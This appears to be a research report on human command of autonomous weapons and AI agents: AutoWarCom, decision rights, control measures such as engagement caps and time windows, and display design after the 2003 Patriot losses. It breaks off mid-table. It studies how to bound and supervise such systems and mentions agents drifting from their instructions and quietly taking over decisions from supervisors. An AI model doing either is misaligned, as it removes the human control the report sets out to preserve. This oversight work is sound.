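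On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, to be led by a four-star officer. It would have "service-like authorities", and Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*). An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing it. Each service will also set up a component command, a headquarters for its own contribution (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army's may be the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which its vice chief of staff was ordered on 1 October to establish (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

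For *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November from the team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser. The memo sets deadlines to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December, nominate its commander by 7 January and reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Initial operational capability means that a headquarters can start doing part of its job, so the command would probably still be short of people and equipment on that date.

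Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. Existing law gives the president a general power to establish such commands, so Congress probably matters most for AutoWarCom's special powers over buying and personnel. West and Strasiser wrote that, without legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". But a secretary can delegate only authority he already has, and a command founded that way might have to coordinate the services rather than direct them. The start-up funds also depend on a budget bill that may not pass, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

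For a theatre headquarters, the most important question is whether AutoWarCom will supply forces or direct them, and most of the evidence suggests it will supply them. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Pentagon Creates 'Autowarcom' to Expand AI and Drone Capabilities* (2026) described a command for "building and providing" autonomous systems across the military. The Senate committee's staff likewise talked about delivering drones to combatant commanders and eventually returning responsibility for raising drone units to the services. According to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary of the Senate bill, regional commands would direct operations in their areas, while the robotics commander would test systems and sign contracts of up to $20 million each.

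The official mission statement is less clear because it combines building and sustaining uncrewed capabilities with an aim to "deliver persistent combat power", which could mean handing over trained units or sending them into battle. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) calls AutoWarCom a functional combatant command, and some commands of that kind do direct operations. Cyber Command's principal mission, for example, is to "direct, synchronize, and coordinate" military cyber operations, under the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* (2022). American law places forces assigned to a combatant command under its commander unless the defence secretary decides otherwise, according to FedLexGraph's *CHAPTER 6*, an unofficial copy of the law. The assignment of drone units will therefore be better evidence of AutoWarCom's role than its name.

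Special Operations Command offers an intermediate model. It trains and equips special forces and buys some of its own equipment, much as a service would, but the regional commander normally has operational control of those forces in a theatre. Under a similar arrangement, AutoWarCom would deliver a drone squadron to the Pacific, and the Pacific commander would decide what it attacks and answer for the result. If AutoWarCom kept control and flew the squadron in support, each headquarters could assume that the other had checked a target for civilians. A supply role avoids that confusion, but it still leaves a conflict of interest if the Senate's testing provision becomes law, because an officer under pressure to deliver drones quickly would also judge whether they were ready.

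### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

Ukraine already has a separate branch that develops and fights with uncrewed systems. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered its creation in February 2024, after drone teams had spent two years developing within ordinary brigades. Robert Brovdi, who had built one of the best-known drone units, took command in June 2025. The branch's brigades and regiments operate along the front, but the ground forces have kept their own drone units, so Ukraine uses two of the arrangements at once.

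Several of the branch's formations began outside it. The Achilles unit started as a battalion of the 92nd Assault Brigade, and K-2 grew out of the 54th Mechanised Brigade. Moving such units into a separate branch spreads their methods and lets commanders concentrate them where the front is weakest. But the brigade that trained a unit then has to build a replacement or ask for support.

In 2025 Brovdi said the branch had about 2 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel and accounted for about a third of enemy targets hit. Even if the count is accurate, it does not show that a separate branch works better, because the branch received some of the best drone units in the country, which might have done as well in their old brigades. Its crews also depend on infantry to hold the ground in front of them.

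Ukraine also let fighting units make some of their own supply decisions. Under a national scheme, units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and spend them on drones they choose. Hegseth's promise to move decisions and money closer to frontline units resembles this, but the United States is building the headquarters first and hopes that the adaptation will follow. Because people piloted most of the Ukrainian drones in this period, the experience is good evidence about how to organise drone crews but weak evidence about who should control software that picks its own tasks.

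### Are agents subordinates or tools?

Writers on agentic AI disagree about its place in the chain of command. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that armed forces should treat agents as subordinates and organise them under commanders. Mission command needs someone to receive the commander's intent, which an agent that chooses its own steps can do and a spreadsheet cannot. Nichols wants commanders to learn what each agent can do, give it an intent suited to those abilities, and build trust by watching how it performs when out of contact with them. He concedes that an agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable by being given a position, so commanders must own "every authority and risk".

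His practical experience comes from running dozens of agents as a hobby since 2023. They look for underpriced computer hardware and keep working when he is out of reach. This shows that one attentive person can direct many agents towards a purpose. But the worst outcome is a bad purchase, and no enemy is feeding the agents false reports.

The usual objection is again that an agent cannot be held accountable. When a colonel gives a lieutenant freedom to choose the method, the lieutenant accepts a legal duty in return. The lieutenant also has a career and a conscience, and must refuse a clearly unlawful order. These are some of the reasons the colonel can leave the lieutenant unsupervised. An agent's training may make it refuse some orders too, but it has no legal duty to do so and nothing to lose. Nichols mentions a British officer's 2020 suggestion to promote a robot to corporal with humans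 under its command, which would give those soldiers a superior whom no court could try.

Nichols's rule that the commander owns every risk answers the legal part of this objection. It helps less in practice, because a commander can be formally responsible for a risk without knowing it exists. Test results that Nichols cites show how this could happen. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander can trust a sergeant who plans river crossings to read a road sign, but a commander who thinks of an agent as a sergeant will wrongly assume that it can do easy tasks because it can do hard ones. Nichols proposes qualifying agents for each task separately, which is closer to how armies certify equipment than to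 how they judge people.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, point out that a system can be autonomous in one function without being autonomous as a whole, and they would set the amount of freedom separately for each function. A system could have more latitude in gathering intelligence, but would need immediate human approval to designate and engage targets. Designers would build in the basic logic, operational commanders would set mission limits, and supervisors in the field could override the system. Annett and Giordano accept that this causes some delay and argue that the delay allows better judgement.

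Under their proposal, an agent that chooses where to look, like the one in the warship example, can still influence targeting decisions even though people approve them. The proposal also spreads oversight over three groups, which lets each blame the others. It needs one commander who answers for the whole arrangement. A framework in the Senate's draft defence bill would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That phrase does not divide the responsibility between the two groups.

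Headquarters staff should draw on both views, briefing an agent as they would a new subordinate, with a purpose and explicit limits, and accounting for it as they would a weapon, with a named person responsible at all times. When a commander is killed or loses contact, a human deputy takes over the command, but an agent must itself be handed to a human deputy, who needs to know that it is running and what it has been told to do.

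### Decision rights for six campaign functions

The decision-rights table below, an illustration for a joint headquarters, puts these principles in a form a watch officer can use. Approving a proposal turns it into an order. A veto stops the proposal, and the person who vetoes it need not offer an alternative. The last column covers changes after approval.

| Function | May propose | May approve | May veto | May change |
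|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | Any directorate or an agent | Intelligence director, who sets priorities | Operations director, if the sensor is protecting troops | An agent, within the priorities; otherwise the intelligence director |
| Campaign planning | Planning team, with or without agents | Commander | Superior commander | Commander |
| Supply and movement | Logistics staff or an agent | Logistics director | Operations director | An agent may reroute convoys on cleared roads; the commander decides which units go short |
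| Targeting | Analysts, subordinate staffs or a program | Commander or a named officer | A country, for its own forces | Anyone involved may suspend a strike; only the approving officer may reinstate it |
| Release of autonomous weapons | Subordinate commander | Commander | A country, for its own weapons | The operator may narrow the limits or stop the attack; only the commander may widen them |
| Missile defence | Air defence staff | Commander, who sets the zone, hours and target types in advance | Operator on watch | The operator may switch to manual; only the commander may widen the limits |

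Agents may propose in several rows but never hold the approval right. They can make changes only within bounds a person has already set. An agent that reroutes a fuel convoy around a damaged bridge is carrying out the logistics director's decision, but only the commander can decide to send the fuel to a different brigade, because that determines which brigade can fight tomorrow.

In most rows, stopping an action is easier than starting it. Any analyst who sees children near a target can suspend the strike, but only the officer who approved it can restart it. Missile defence is an awkward exception, since an operator who switches the system to manual may leave the port exposed. The operator still needs the right to switch in case the system starts tracking an airliner, and the commander needs to know at once when someone has done so.

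Lawyers have no veto in the table because they normally advise commanders rather than command. A headquarters could require a commander who overrules legal advice on a target to record the reason. It could also give software a limited veto, such as automatically blocking any strike near a protected site unless a named officer lifts the block. The block would fail if its list of sites were wrong, and it would not have stopped the Belgrade embassy bombing if it had relied on the same outdated databases.

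To check whether practice matches the table, a staff can review twenty decisions from the previous week and identify who actually made each one. If the intelligence director has approved every change an agent proposed, usually within seconds, the agent is probably already making those decisions.

### National limits in a coalition

In a coalition, some of these rights belong to governments outside the headquarters. Countries attach conditions, often called caveats, to the forces they lend, and these can also apply to shared equipment. NATO owns a fleet of AWACS radar aircraft with multinational crews, but Germany still decided what its own crew members could do in them. When the alliance took on operations over Libya in March 2011, Germany, which had declined to take part, withdrew its crew members from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean.

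AI systems make it harder to follow the limits that countries in a coalition place on their forces and data. Suppose three countries are defending a port together. One supplies drone imagery on condition that nobody uses it to select targets. Another requires a person to approve every strike by its forces. A third allows its loitering munitions to choose among military vehicles inside an agreed zone. If an AI agent combines the imagery with other reports in a summary, the summary can omit the first country's condition. A targeting program may then use the summary to propose a strike, even though the first country prohibited that use of its imagery.

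One remedy is to attach each country's conditions to its data and make every product inherit the strictest condition among its sources. This protects the country that supplied the imagery. But agents combine many sources, so after a few steps almost everything in the headquarters could carry the strictest label, including reports that barely used the restricted imagery. The staff would then need an officer from the supplying country who can release a product quickly.

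Coalition air headquarters already use national representatives, known as red card holders, who can withdraw their country's forces from a mission. This arrangement depends on the representatives having time to read the proposals. An officer who can examine 40 proposed strikes a day cannot examine 400, and her government would have to trust any program that sorted them for her. Her veto also applies only to her own country's forces and data. If she withdraws her country's imagery, the commander has to decide whether the remaining evidence justifies a strike by another country's forces.

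A coalition could apply the strictest national rule on AI to every member or keep separate rules for each country's forces. A single rule is simple to explain and hard to misapply, but it lets the most cautious member limit what the others can do, including in missile defence, where those limits may lead to deaths. Separate rules leave more options open but give the staff more work, because they have to record each country's conditions as control measures in the order. Separate rules are usually workable for weapons because each munition has an owner. They are harder to apply to shared software, since one update changes the tool for every member. Members need to agree beforehand who can approve an update and whether a country may keep using the old version. They also remain dependent on a supplier that may answer to only one of their governments.

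## Writing orders and limits for machines

Control measures are limits written into an order, and human units have always worked under them. A battalion gets a boundary it may not cross, a time before which it may not fire and a list of buildings to leave alone. If the boundary makes no sense on the ground, the battalion commander can call headquarters and ask why it is there. A machine may apply the same boundary exactly as drawn, mistakes included, so the staff has to put into the order much of what a human subordinate would work out alone.

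### From intent to limits

An enemy armoured brigade moves at night along a coastal road it shares with refugees. A commander might intend to delay the brigade until reinforcements land at the port on the fourth day, and to keep the road usable for refugees. A human officer could work from that intent, but a loitering munition cannot measure "delay" or "usable". It can measure its own position, the time, the number of attacks so far, and how closely a shape on the road matches the vehicles in its training data.

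The staff turns the commander's intent into limits phrase by phrase. Each phrase needs something the munition can measure, a value that marks the limit, an action to take at that value, and a record that an officer can check the next morning. "Keep the road usable" might become a ban on strikes within 300 metres of the road's two bridges, because a burning tank on a bridge blocks refugees as well as the enemy. Each translation loses part of the intent. This one protects the bridges but not a narrow cutting through the cliffs that the staff overlooked. The order should state the original intent next to the limits, so that the officers on watch can tell when the limits no longer serve it.

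When recognition software fails, limits on area, time and number hold up better than limits on target type. They depend on navigation, a clock and a counter, which keep working when the munition mistakes a tractor for a tank, while a limit on target type depends on the same software that made the mistake. A limit is also more reliable if a separate program enforces it by blocking the weapon's release, because the block will hold whatever the AI model computes. An instruction typed into a language model is less reliable because all the other text the model has processed also affects its output, and a long-running agent can gradually depart from the instruction, which researchers call goal drift.

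### The control measures

The chair's December 2025 draft for the Geneva talks, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed four limits on the scale of an operation: types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegations to keep these limits in the final report, but the limit on engagements was dropped in the last week of the talks. A headquarters can still set its own limit on the number of engagements.

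An area limit sets where a system may search and, usually within that, where it may strike. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for enough testing and training to give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2012 version limited only the time frame. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, so the wording may have changed again. The boundary also needs a margin for navigation error. If jamming can shift a munition's estimate of its position by 400 metres, the staff should draw the boundary 400 metres inside the real limit.

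A time window confines strikes to the hours when civilians are least likely to be present. For example, drone footage from the past week might show that few refugees use the coastal road between one and four in the morning. A window based on that footage assumes that refugees will keep to the same pattern, which can fail if a rumour prompts a whole town to flee during those hours.

The target class lists what the system may attack. Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, but the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that these constraints are loosening. In August, the ICRC asked delegations in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to restore the limit to objects that are military by nature, which earlier drafts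 had contained. That limit has a military disadvantage, because munitions that may attack only tanks cannot be used against an enemy that moves its fuel in civilian lorries. But a staff that adds lorries to the list also adds many of the vehicles refugees travel in.

An engagement cap is the number of attacks a system may carry out before a person must authorise more. The cap has to apply to the whole group, because ten reusable drones with a cap of three each can attack thirty times before a person must authorise more. Keeping a shared count requires links between the drones, which the enemy may jam. With loitering munitions, which destroy themselves when they attack, the surest way to enforce a cap of three is to launch only three.

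The conditions under which a system must ask a human are harder to write. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, explains why it is not enough to require the system to ask when its confidence falls below a threshold such as 90%. A sensor can report 95% confidence that an enemy truck is ahead when it has detected only cardboard wheels cut out as a decoy. In fog, it may classify every vehicle as a truck. The figure measures how well the image fits the model, so it can be high even when the identification is wrong. Some conditions should therefore not depend on confidence, such as a rule that the system must ask before its first attack each night or when the number of targets suddenly rises sharply. Each request takes up an operator's time, and the order must specify that the system holds its fire while it waits.

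The order needs a separate line on what the system does when it loses contact, because jamming tends to come just when the enemy is doing something important. The system can stop, carry on within its existing limits or carry on within narrower ones. The GGE on LAWS wanted weapons that people can deactivate in time, or that disable or destroy themselves. That suits a munition over a road, but a ship's missile defence that shuts down whenever its link fails leaves the ship open to attack, so it should usually continue within limits the commander set beforehand.

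A time window sets the hours of attack on a given night, while an expiry date ends the whole permission unless someone renews it. Expiry prevents the permission from staying in force after the headquarters has moved or changed commander, or its staff have forgotten that the system is running.

The same measures also apply to headquarters software. For an agent that directs surveillance drones, the "area" is the set of databases and sensors it may use, and the "target class" is the kind of task it may issue. A cap might let it redirect two drones per hour before the intelligence director has to review any more changes. If it loses a data feed, it should mark the part of its picture that relied on that feed as out of date. Its permissions should expire at the end of the campaign phase.

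### The arithmetic of an engagement cap

Suppose that in 2% of its attacks a system hits something other than what the software took it for. If each attack is independent of the others, the chance of at least one error in *n* attacks is

P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

With a cap of 12 engagements between human authorisations, the chance of at least one error before a person looks is 21.5%. With a cap of 3 it is 5.9%.

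The smaller cap helps only if someone looks at the first three strikes, finds the mistake and withholds the next three. It does not make the system more accurate. Four batches of three are still 12 attacks, and if an officer authorises each batch without examining the last, the chance of an error over the night is still 21.5%.

The 2% also has to be a share of attacks. Test reports may give a different figure, the share of civilian vehicles that the software mistakes for military ones. If 1,000 refugee vehicles and 20 tanks use the road, software with a 2% error rate on that measure would mark 20 refugee vehicles as targets. Even if it also found every tank, half its attacks would be on refugee vehicles.

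The formula's least safe assumption is that errors are independent. Twelve tired soldiers will probably make different mistakes, but twelve copies of one program looking through the same fog tend to make the same one. In an extreme case, a system that makes 12 attacks a night is perfect on 98 nights out of 100, and on the other two, fog makes it misread every vehicle. The average error rate is still 2%, and the chance of any error on a given night falls to only 2% under either cap, but a night with errors has 12 wrong strikes in a row. The chance of three or more wrong strikes out of 12 is therefore 2%, some 13 times the roughly 0.15% it would be if errors were independent.

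In a milder and more realistic case, suppose the error rate is 1% on 95 nights out of 100 and 21% on the five foggy ones, which again averages 2%. On a foggy night, 12 attacks have a 94% chance of including at least one error, and three attacks have a 51% chance. Staff using the 2% average would have planned on 21.5% and 5.9%. An enemy can also create the bad conditions by building more decoys of the kind that worked the first time.

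A low cap is therefore more useful than the simple formula suggests, because it limits how often the system can repeat the same mistake before a person sees it. The staff should set the cap using the error rate for the weather and terrain expected that night. They should also treat all units running the same software version as one system, since a flaw that shows up on the coastal road is probably present on the next front too.

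### Meaningful human command

Limits don't specify what a machine should do within them. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose using mission command, in which a human commander sets the purpose, the bounds and the acceptable risk, and the machine controls the execution. They want this to replace meaningful human control, which they take to mean direct oversight with the ability to intervene. They argue that such oversight needs a steady link that an enemy can jam, and that it gives up the speed that makes armed forces want autonomous systems.

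A fictional evacuation illustrates how a commander might set orders and limits for a machine. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and anti-aircraft threats rule out a helicopter, so the commander chooses an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered track and a steep, well-hidden path. For each, it estimates the time, exposure, energy use and chance of a breakdown. The commander picks the covered track and ranks concealment above speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure rises above normal limits. It must also notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a deviation adds more than 5% to the travel time. It then repeats the main points of the order back to the commander, a step soldiers call a back-brief.

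On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3% to the journey and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails in a communications dead zone, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the notification partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches surgery.

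Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the initiative a good subordinate would show, but it also exposes two gaps in the order. The commander never specified what to do if a notification failed, so the vehicle had to infer this from the commander's intent. The order also didn't require a running total of added time to check against the limit. If the 7% came on top of the earlier delay, the vehicle was nearly 10% late, but it is unclear from the story whether it did.

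An ambulance that lost contact was right to carry on, because stopping might have killed the patient. An armed vehicle that did the same would have widened its own limits where nobody could stop it. The Department of Defense wants weapons to stop instead, or get an operator's input. A reasonable rule for both is that a system out of contact should do whatever would cause the least harm if its understanding of the situation turns out to be wrong.

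The proposal also revises R. J. Bunker's assessment of which mission-command principles a machine can meet, written for the Association of the United States Army in 2020.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | In part | Yes |
| Mission orders | In part | Yes |
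| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Trust stays at "no" because the vehicle cannot trust the commander, even though the commander can have confidence in the vehicle. The four upgrades rely heavily on the evacuation story, in which the vehicle interprets the intent correctly, but a story cannot show that real vehicles will. Hepworth and colleagues write that nobody has measured, or even defined, a machine's understanding in this setting, so the "yes" for shared understanding is hard to test. The "yes" for risk acceptance is also doubtful. Software can estimate the risk of each route, but in the story the commander accepted that risk.

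Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, wanted commanders to settle more in advance. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they would refuse if they became unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would cover:

- the system's capabilities and weaknesses;
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs;
- the missions it may carry out;
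- the legal obligations that apply;
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- which behaviour the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does;
- safety procedures;
- what to do with damaged machines;
- the records it must keep.

Before signing, the commander would rehearse in simulation with lawyers and engineers. They would slow the simulation down for a system that reacts faster than people can follow, and speed it up for one that spends weeks crossing an ocean.

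### Synthesized Command and Control

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that final approval of a strike is a weak form of human control. By the time a person reviews the strike, they write in Breaking Defense, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving fewer options. Requiring human approval at every earlier step would restore those options but slow the process down. Annett and Giordano instead propose building the commander's intent and the rules of engagement into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights that act on every step.

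They describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where the frequency *f* is how often a component of that behaviour changes. The commander's intent and policy limits are at the low end because they change slowly. Reactions to a new radar contact are at the high end. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part, and S(f) is the behaviour that results. In the simplest reading,

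S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

The weighting W works like an equaliser that turns down the treble in a recording. If W is 1 for the slow components and 0.3 for the fast ones, a patrol boat holds to its mission and reacts only weakly to each new contact. In open water with no civilian shipping, the commander could raise the weight on the fast components to 0.8 to allow more improvisation.

The spectrum conveys the aim well but is not yet a design. Annett and Giordano give no units for A, no method for choosing W and no results from a working system. Frequency also does not separate lawful acts from unlawful ones, since a strike on a tank and a strike on an ambulance are equally sudden. The law forbids some acts outright, but a weight can only make an act less likely. The constraints that go with the weights would have to rule out the forbidden acts, and those constraints are ordinary control measures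 in another form.

Annett and Giordano have also changed their position. In September 2025, they wrote that AI systems could not yet interpret intent accurately, and they wanted immediate human approval of each engagement. In April 2026, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) called for mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, auditable decision logs, and deeper human involvement as the risk rises. A month later, Annett and Giordano placed authority in "the design and calibration of decision environments". In September 2026, *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) applied the model to the US Army's planning process, with separate roles for commanders, staffs and AI systems at each stage.

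The April version would be easier to command. If a weight that an engineer set last winter sends the boats the wrong way, the commander who answers for it may not be able to find the weight, let alone change it. But built-in limits also govern decisions that no order covers individually, such as which targets a program ranks first. They suit rules that hold for the whole campaign, like a list of protected sites or a country's conditions on its data, while limits for one night on one road belong in an order the commander can read.

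### Unclear, disputed and outdated intent

Both proposals need an intent clear enough to encode, and many intents are not. "Delay the brigade" could mean destroying its leading tanks or cratering the road. Human officers draw on years of shared training to choose between such readings. Nichols, writing in War on the Rocks, replies from experience that agents can receive intent, and that he learned to convey it by failing and refining. A headquarters can do the same in exercises, where failure does little harm. The staff will learn more by asking the system what it would do if a refugee bus broke down beside a tank than by having it repeat the order in a back-brief, because software can repeat an order and still act on a different reading of it.

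Allies may also disagree about intent. They may agree to "weaken" an enemy because the word commits none of them to a number, but software needs one. Their doctrines also differ on what mission command involves. In the comparison by Hepworth and colleagues, risk acceptance appears in the Australian, American and Canadian doctrines but not in the British, New Zealand or NATO ones. Writing a threshold has the advantage of exposing disagreements over intent before anyone fires. If the governments refuse to resolve them, the order has to follow the strictest reading or use only the forces of those who agree.

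The most serious objection is that events make any intent out of date, however clear it is. Devitt concedes that advance care directives in medicine have often failed to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition near the end of life changes quickly and no earlier conversation covers every possibility. War is no more predictable, and Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be confined to a few functions and will not change their minds about the agreement.

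That is a fair answer for a torpedo with one task, but a weaker one for an agent that can reorder its own priorities. Even a perfectly obedient machine may carry out an agreement that no longer makes sense. Short expiry times protect better, because each renewal makes a person look at the road again. But a headquarters that renews permissions nightly for 40 systems has 40 more decisions to make every day, and tired officers may start renewing them by habit.

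### A sample order

The order below covers one night of attacks on the coastal road. The numbers are illustrative, and a real staff would take its own from tests and recent surveillance.

| Order to the loitering munition unit | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| **Purpose.** Delay the armoured brigade until our reinforcements land on day four. Keep the road usable for refugees. If you cannot do both, keep the road usable. | Operators having to guess which aim comes first |
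| **Area.** Strike only between the river mouth and the lighthouse, within 200 metres of the road. Do not strike within 300 metres of either bridge or any village. | A munition following a tank into a village, or a wreck blocking a bridge |
| **Time.** Strike only between 01:00 and 04:00. | Attacks at the hours when most refugees travel |
| **Targets.** Strike only tanks and other tracked armoured vehicles. Do not strike lorries, buses or cars, even if they carry soldiers. | Attacks on vehicles that may have gone back to civilian use |
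| **Cap.** Launch no more than three munitions at a time. Launch no more until the duty officer has seen images of every strike and authorised the next three. | One software error repeating itself all night |
| **Asking.** Hold fire and ask the operator before the first strike, if people on foot or civilian vehicles are within 150 metres of the target, or if more than ten targets appear within ten minutes. | Harm to bystanders, and confident mistakes about decoys |
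| **Lost contact.** If the link fails for 30 seconds, begin no new attack and fly to the holding area at sea. If it does not return within 20 minutes, disarm and ditch there. | Attacks based on an outdated view of the road |
| **Changes.** The operator may tighten any limit or stop the attack. Only the commander may loosen a limit. The software may change none of them. | Limits widening through small adjustments that nobody approved |
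| **Records.** Keep the images, time and position for every strike and every request to the operator. | A review that has to rely on memory |
| **Expiry.** This permission ends at 04:00. It ends sooner if the commander hands over or anyone updates the software. | Last night's judgement governing tonight's road |

Before issuing the order, the staff can test it against a scenario in which a refugee column turns onto the road at two in the morning. If the munitions detect people or cars near a tank, they hold fire and refer the decision to an officer. If jamming cuts the link, they start no new attacks. The dangerous case is fog that makes the software mistake the refugees' tractors for armoured vehicles, because it may then detect no civilians and refer nothing to an officer. Up to three munitions could hit the column before an officer sees any images. The commander has to decide whether delaying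 the brigade justifies that risk. Lowering the cap from three to one would require a person's decision before every launch, but more tanks would probably reach the port.

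## Designing displays and staffing the supervision

The order for the coastal road relies on an operator and a duty officer to catch the munitions' mistakes. They can do this only if their screens show the information they need and they have time to read it. American air-defence crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq could hold fire, but their screens showed too little for them to judge when they should.

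### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies what the radar detects, and the crew can either let the system fire automatically or decide themselves whether to fire. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first, on 23 March, was the British Tornado. It was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software compared flight profiles with criteria meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A British inquiry later found those criteria much too broad for a war against Iraq. The jet's identification transponder was also probably not working, and the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew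 saw little of the wider air picture. They saw a symbol for a missile heading towards them and fired in self-defence.

Ten days later a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the launchers were on standby as a precaution after the first loss. When a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screen, the unit ordered its launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people giving the order thought they were only preparing to fire, and nothing made it obvious to them that the order would launch a missile.

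*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the losses of friendly aircraft to Patriot batteries as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The established practice of defaulting to automatic settings made the failures worse, and the crews' training gave them little reason to doubt an alarm. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, misclassifying even a small share of them as missiles could produce more false alarms than there were real missiles.

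The panel wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training. A software release in 2004 made Patriot better at telling types of target apart. Training seems to have changed less. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the incidents, was still warning in 2017 that crews' training relied too much on drill and taught them too little about judging doubtful tracks. The American directive on autonomous weapons now requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such an interface would have helped most with the Hornet. The Tornado's crew might still have died, because a clearer display would still have shown the wrong classification.

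### What the display has to show

The table applies six requirements to one request from a loitering munition over the coastal road. The readings are invented.

| The display shows | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of the data | Drone video, 4 seconds old. List of protected sites, last checked 6 days ago. | An officer approves a strike using an old address, as in Belgrade in 1999. |
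| Observation, separate from inference | Observed: tracked vehicle, hot engine, 18 km/h. Inferred: tank. | The officer sees only a tank symbol and cannot notice that a tractor fits the same observations. |
| Uncertainty | In fog, 14 of the last 20 identifications were right. | A score of 95% looks the same in fog as on a clear night. |
| Rejected options | Wait for the vehicle to pass the houses: rejected, because it may reach the port. | The officer compares targets without seeing that waiting was possible. |
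| Limits in force | Two of three launches used. Strikes end at 04:00. Mode: ask before firing. | The crew thinks a system is waiting when it is free to fire. |
| Time left to intervene | 21 seconds to call off the attack. | The officer decides in time for the clock but too late for the weapon. |

Separating observation from inference matters most when the software is wrong, because it gives the supervisor something to check. The Patriot crew could not see the aircraft, but a display that listed the track's speed, height and rate of descent beside the word "missile" would have shown them how weak the evidence was. Such figures also have to be easy to read. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of too little trust in a machine, because the ship's computer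 had correct information and the crew rejected it, but the display was also partly to blame. The airliner was climbing, but the large screens did not show altitude, and crew members under stress misread a changing number on a small screen as a descent, a mistake that an upward arrow would have made less likely.

Designers are most likely to leave out the rejected options, since a screen looks cleaner without them. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander gives a visible option too much weight, from a narrowing of the decision in which other options "never appear at all". Thinking more carefully about the three plans on the screen does not help if the software discarded a better one. Since a program may discard thousands of options, too many for anyone to read, a workable compromise is to show the best option that each limit or assumption eliminated.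 For example, if the software dropped a plan only because it assumed that a bridge was closed, an engineer in the room may know that the bridge reopened that morning.

The display should count down to the supervisor's last chance to turn the munition away, rather than to impact, and should state what happens at zero. Suppose a munition's dive takes 30 seconds and it cannot turn away in the last 5. The video takes 2 seconds to reach the supervisor, and a command takes another 2 to get back. When the first image of the dive appears, the supervisor has 30 − 5 − 2 − 2 = 21 seconds to see it, understand it and react.

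Many command systems reduce this information to coloured lights. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, written for NATO's command and control centre of excellence, describes dashboards on which a full set of green signals can trigger action without human input, as in missile defence. Green means that each component has met its standard, not that the object on the radar is a missile. A headquarters should therefore keep signals about component status visibly separate from signals about what the object is.

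### How much engagement each level of autonomy needs

An officer reading a map made by software has a different task from one watching armed drones. Annett and Giordano set out five levels of autonomy, and the human engagement each requires, in their 2026 series on "losing the loop" for the National Defense University. The table condenses theirs and adds an example for each level.

| Level | What the system does | Main risk | Engagement required | Example |
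|---|---|---|---|---|
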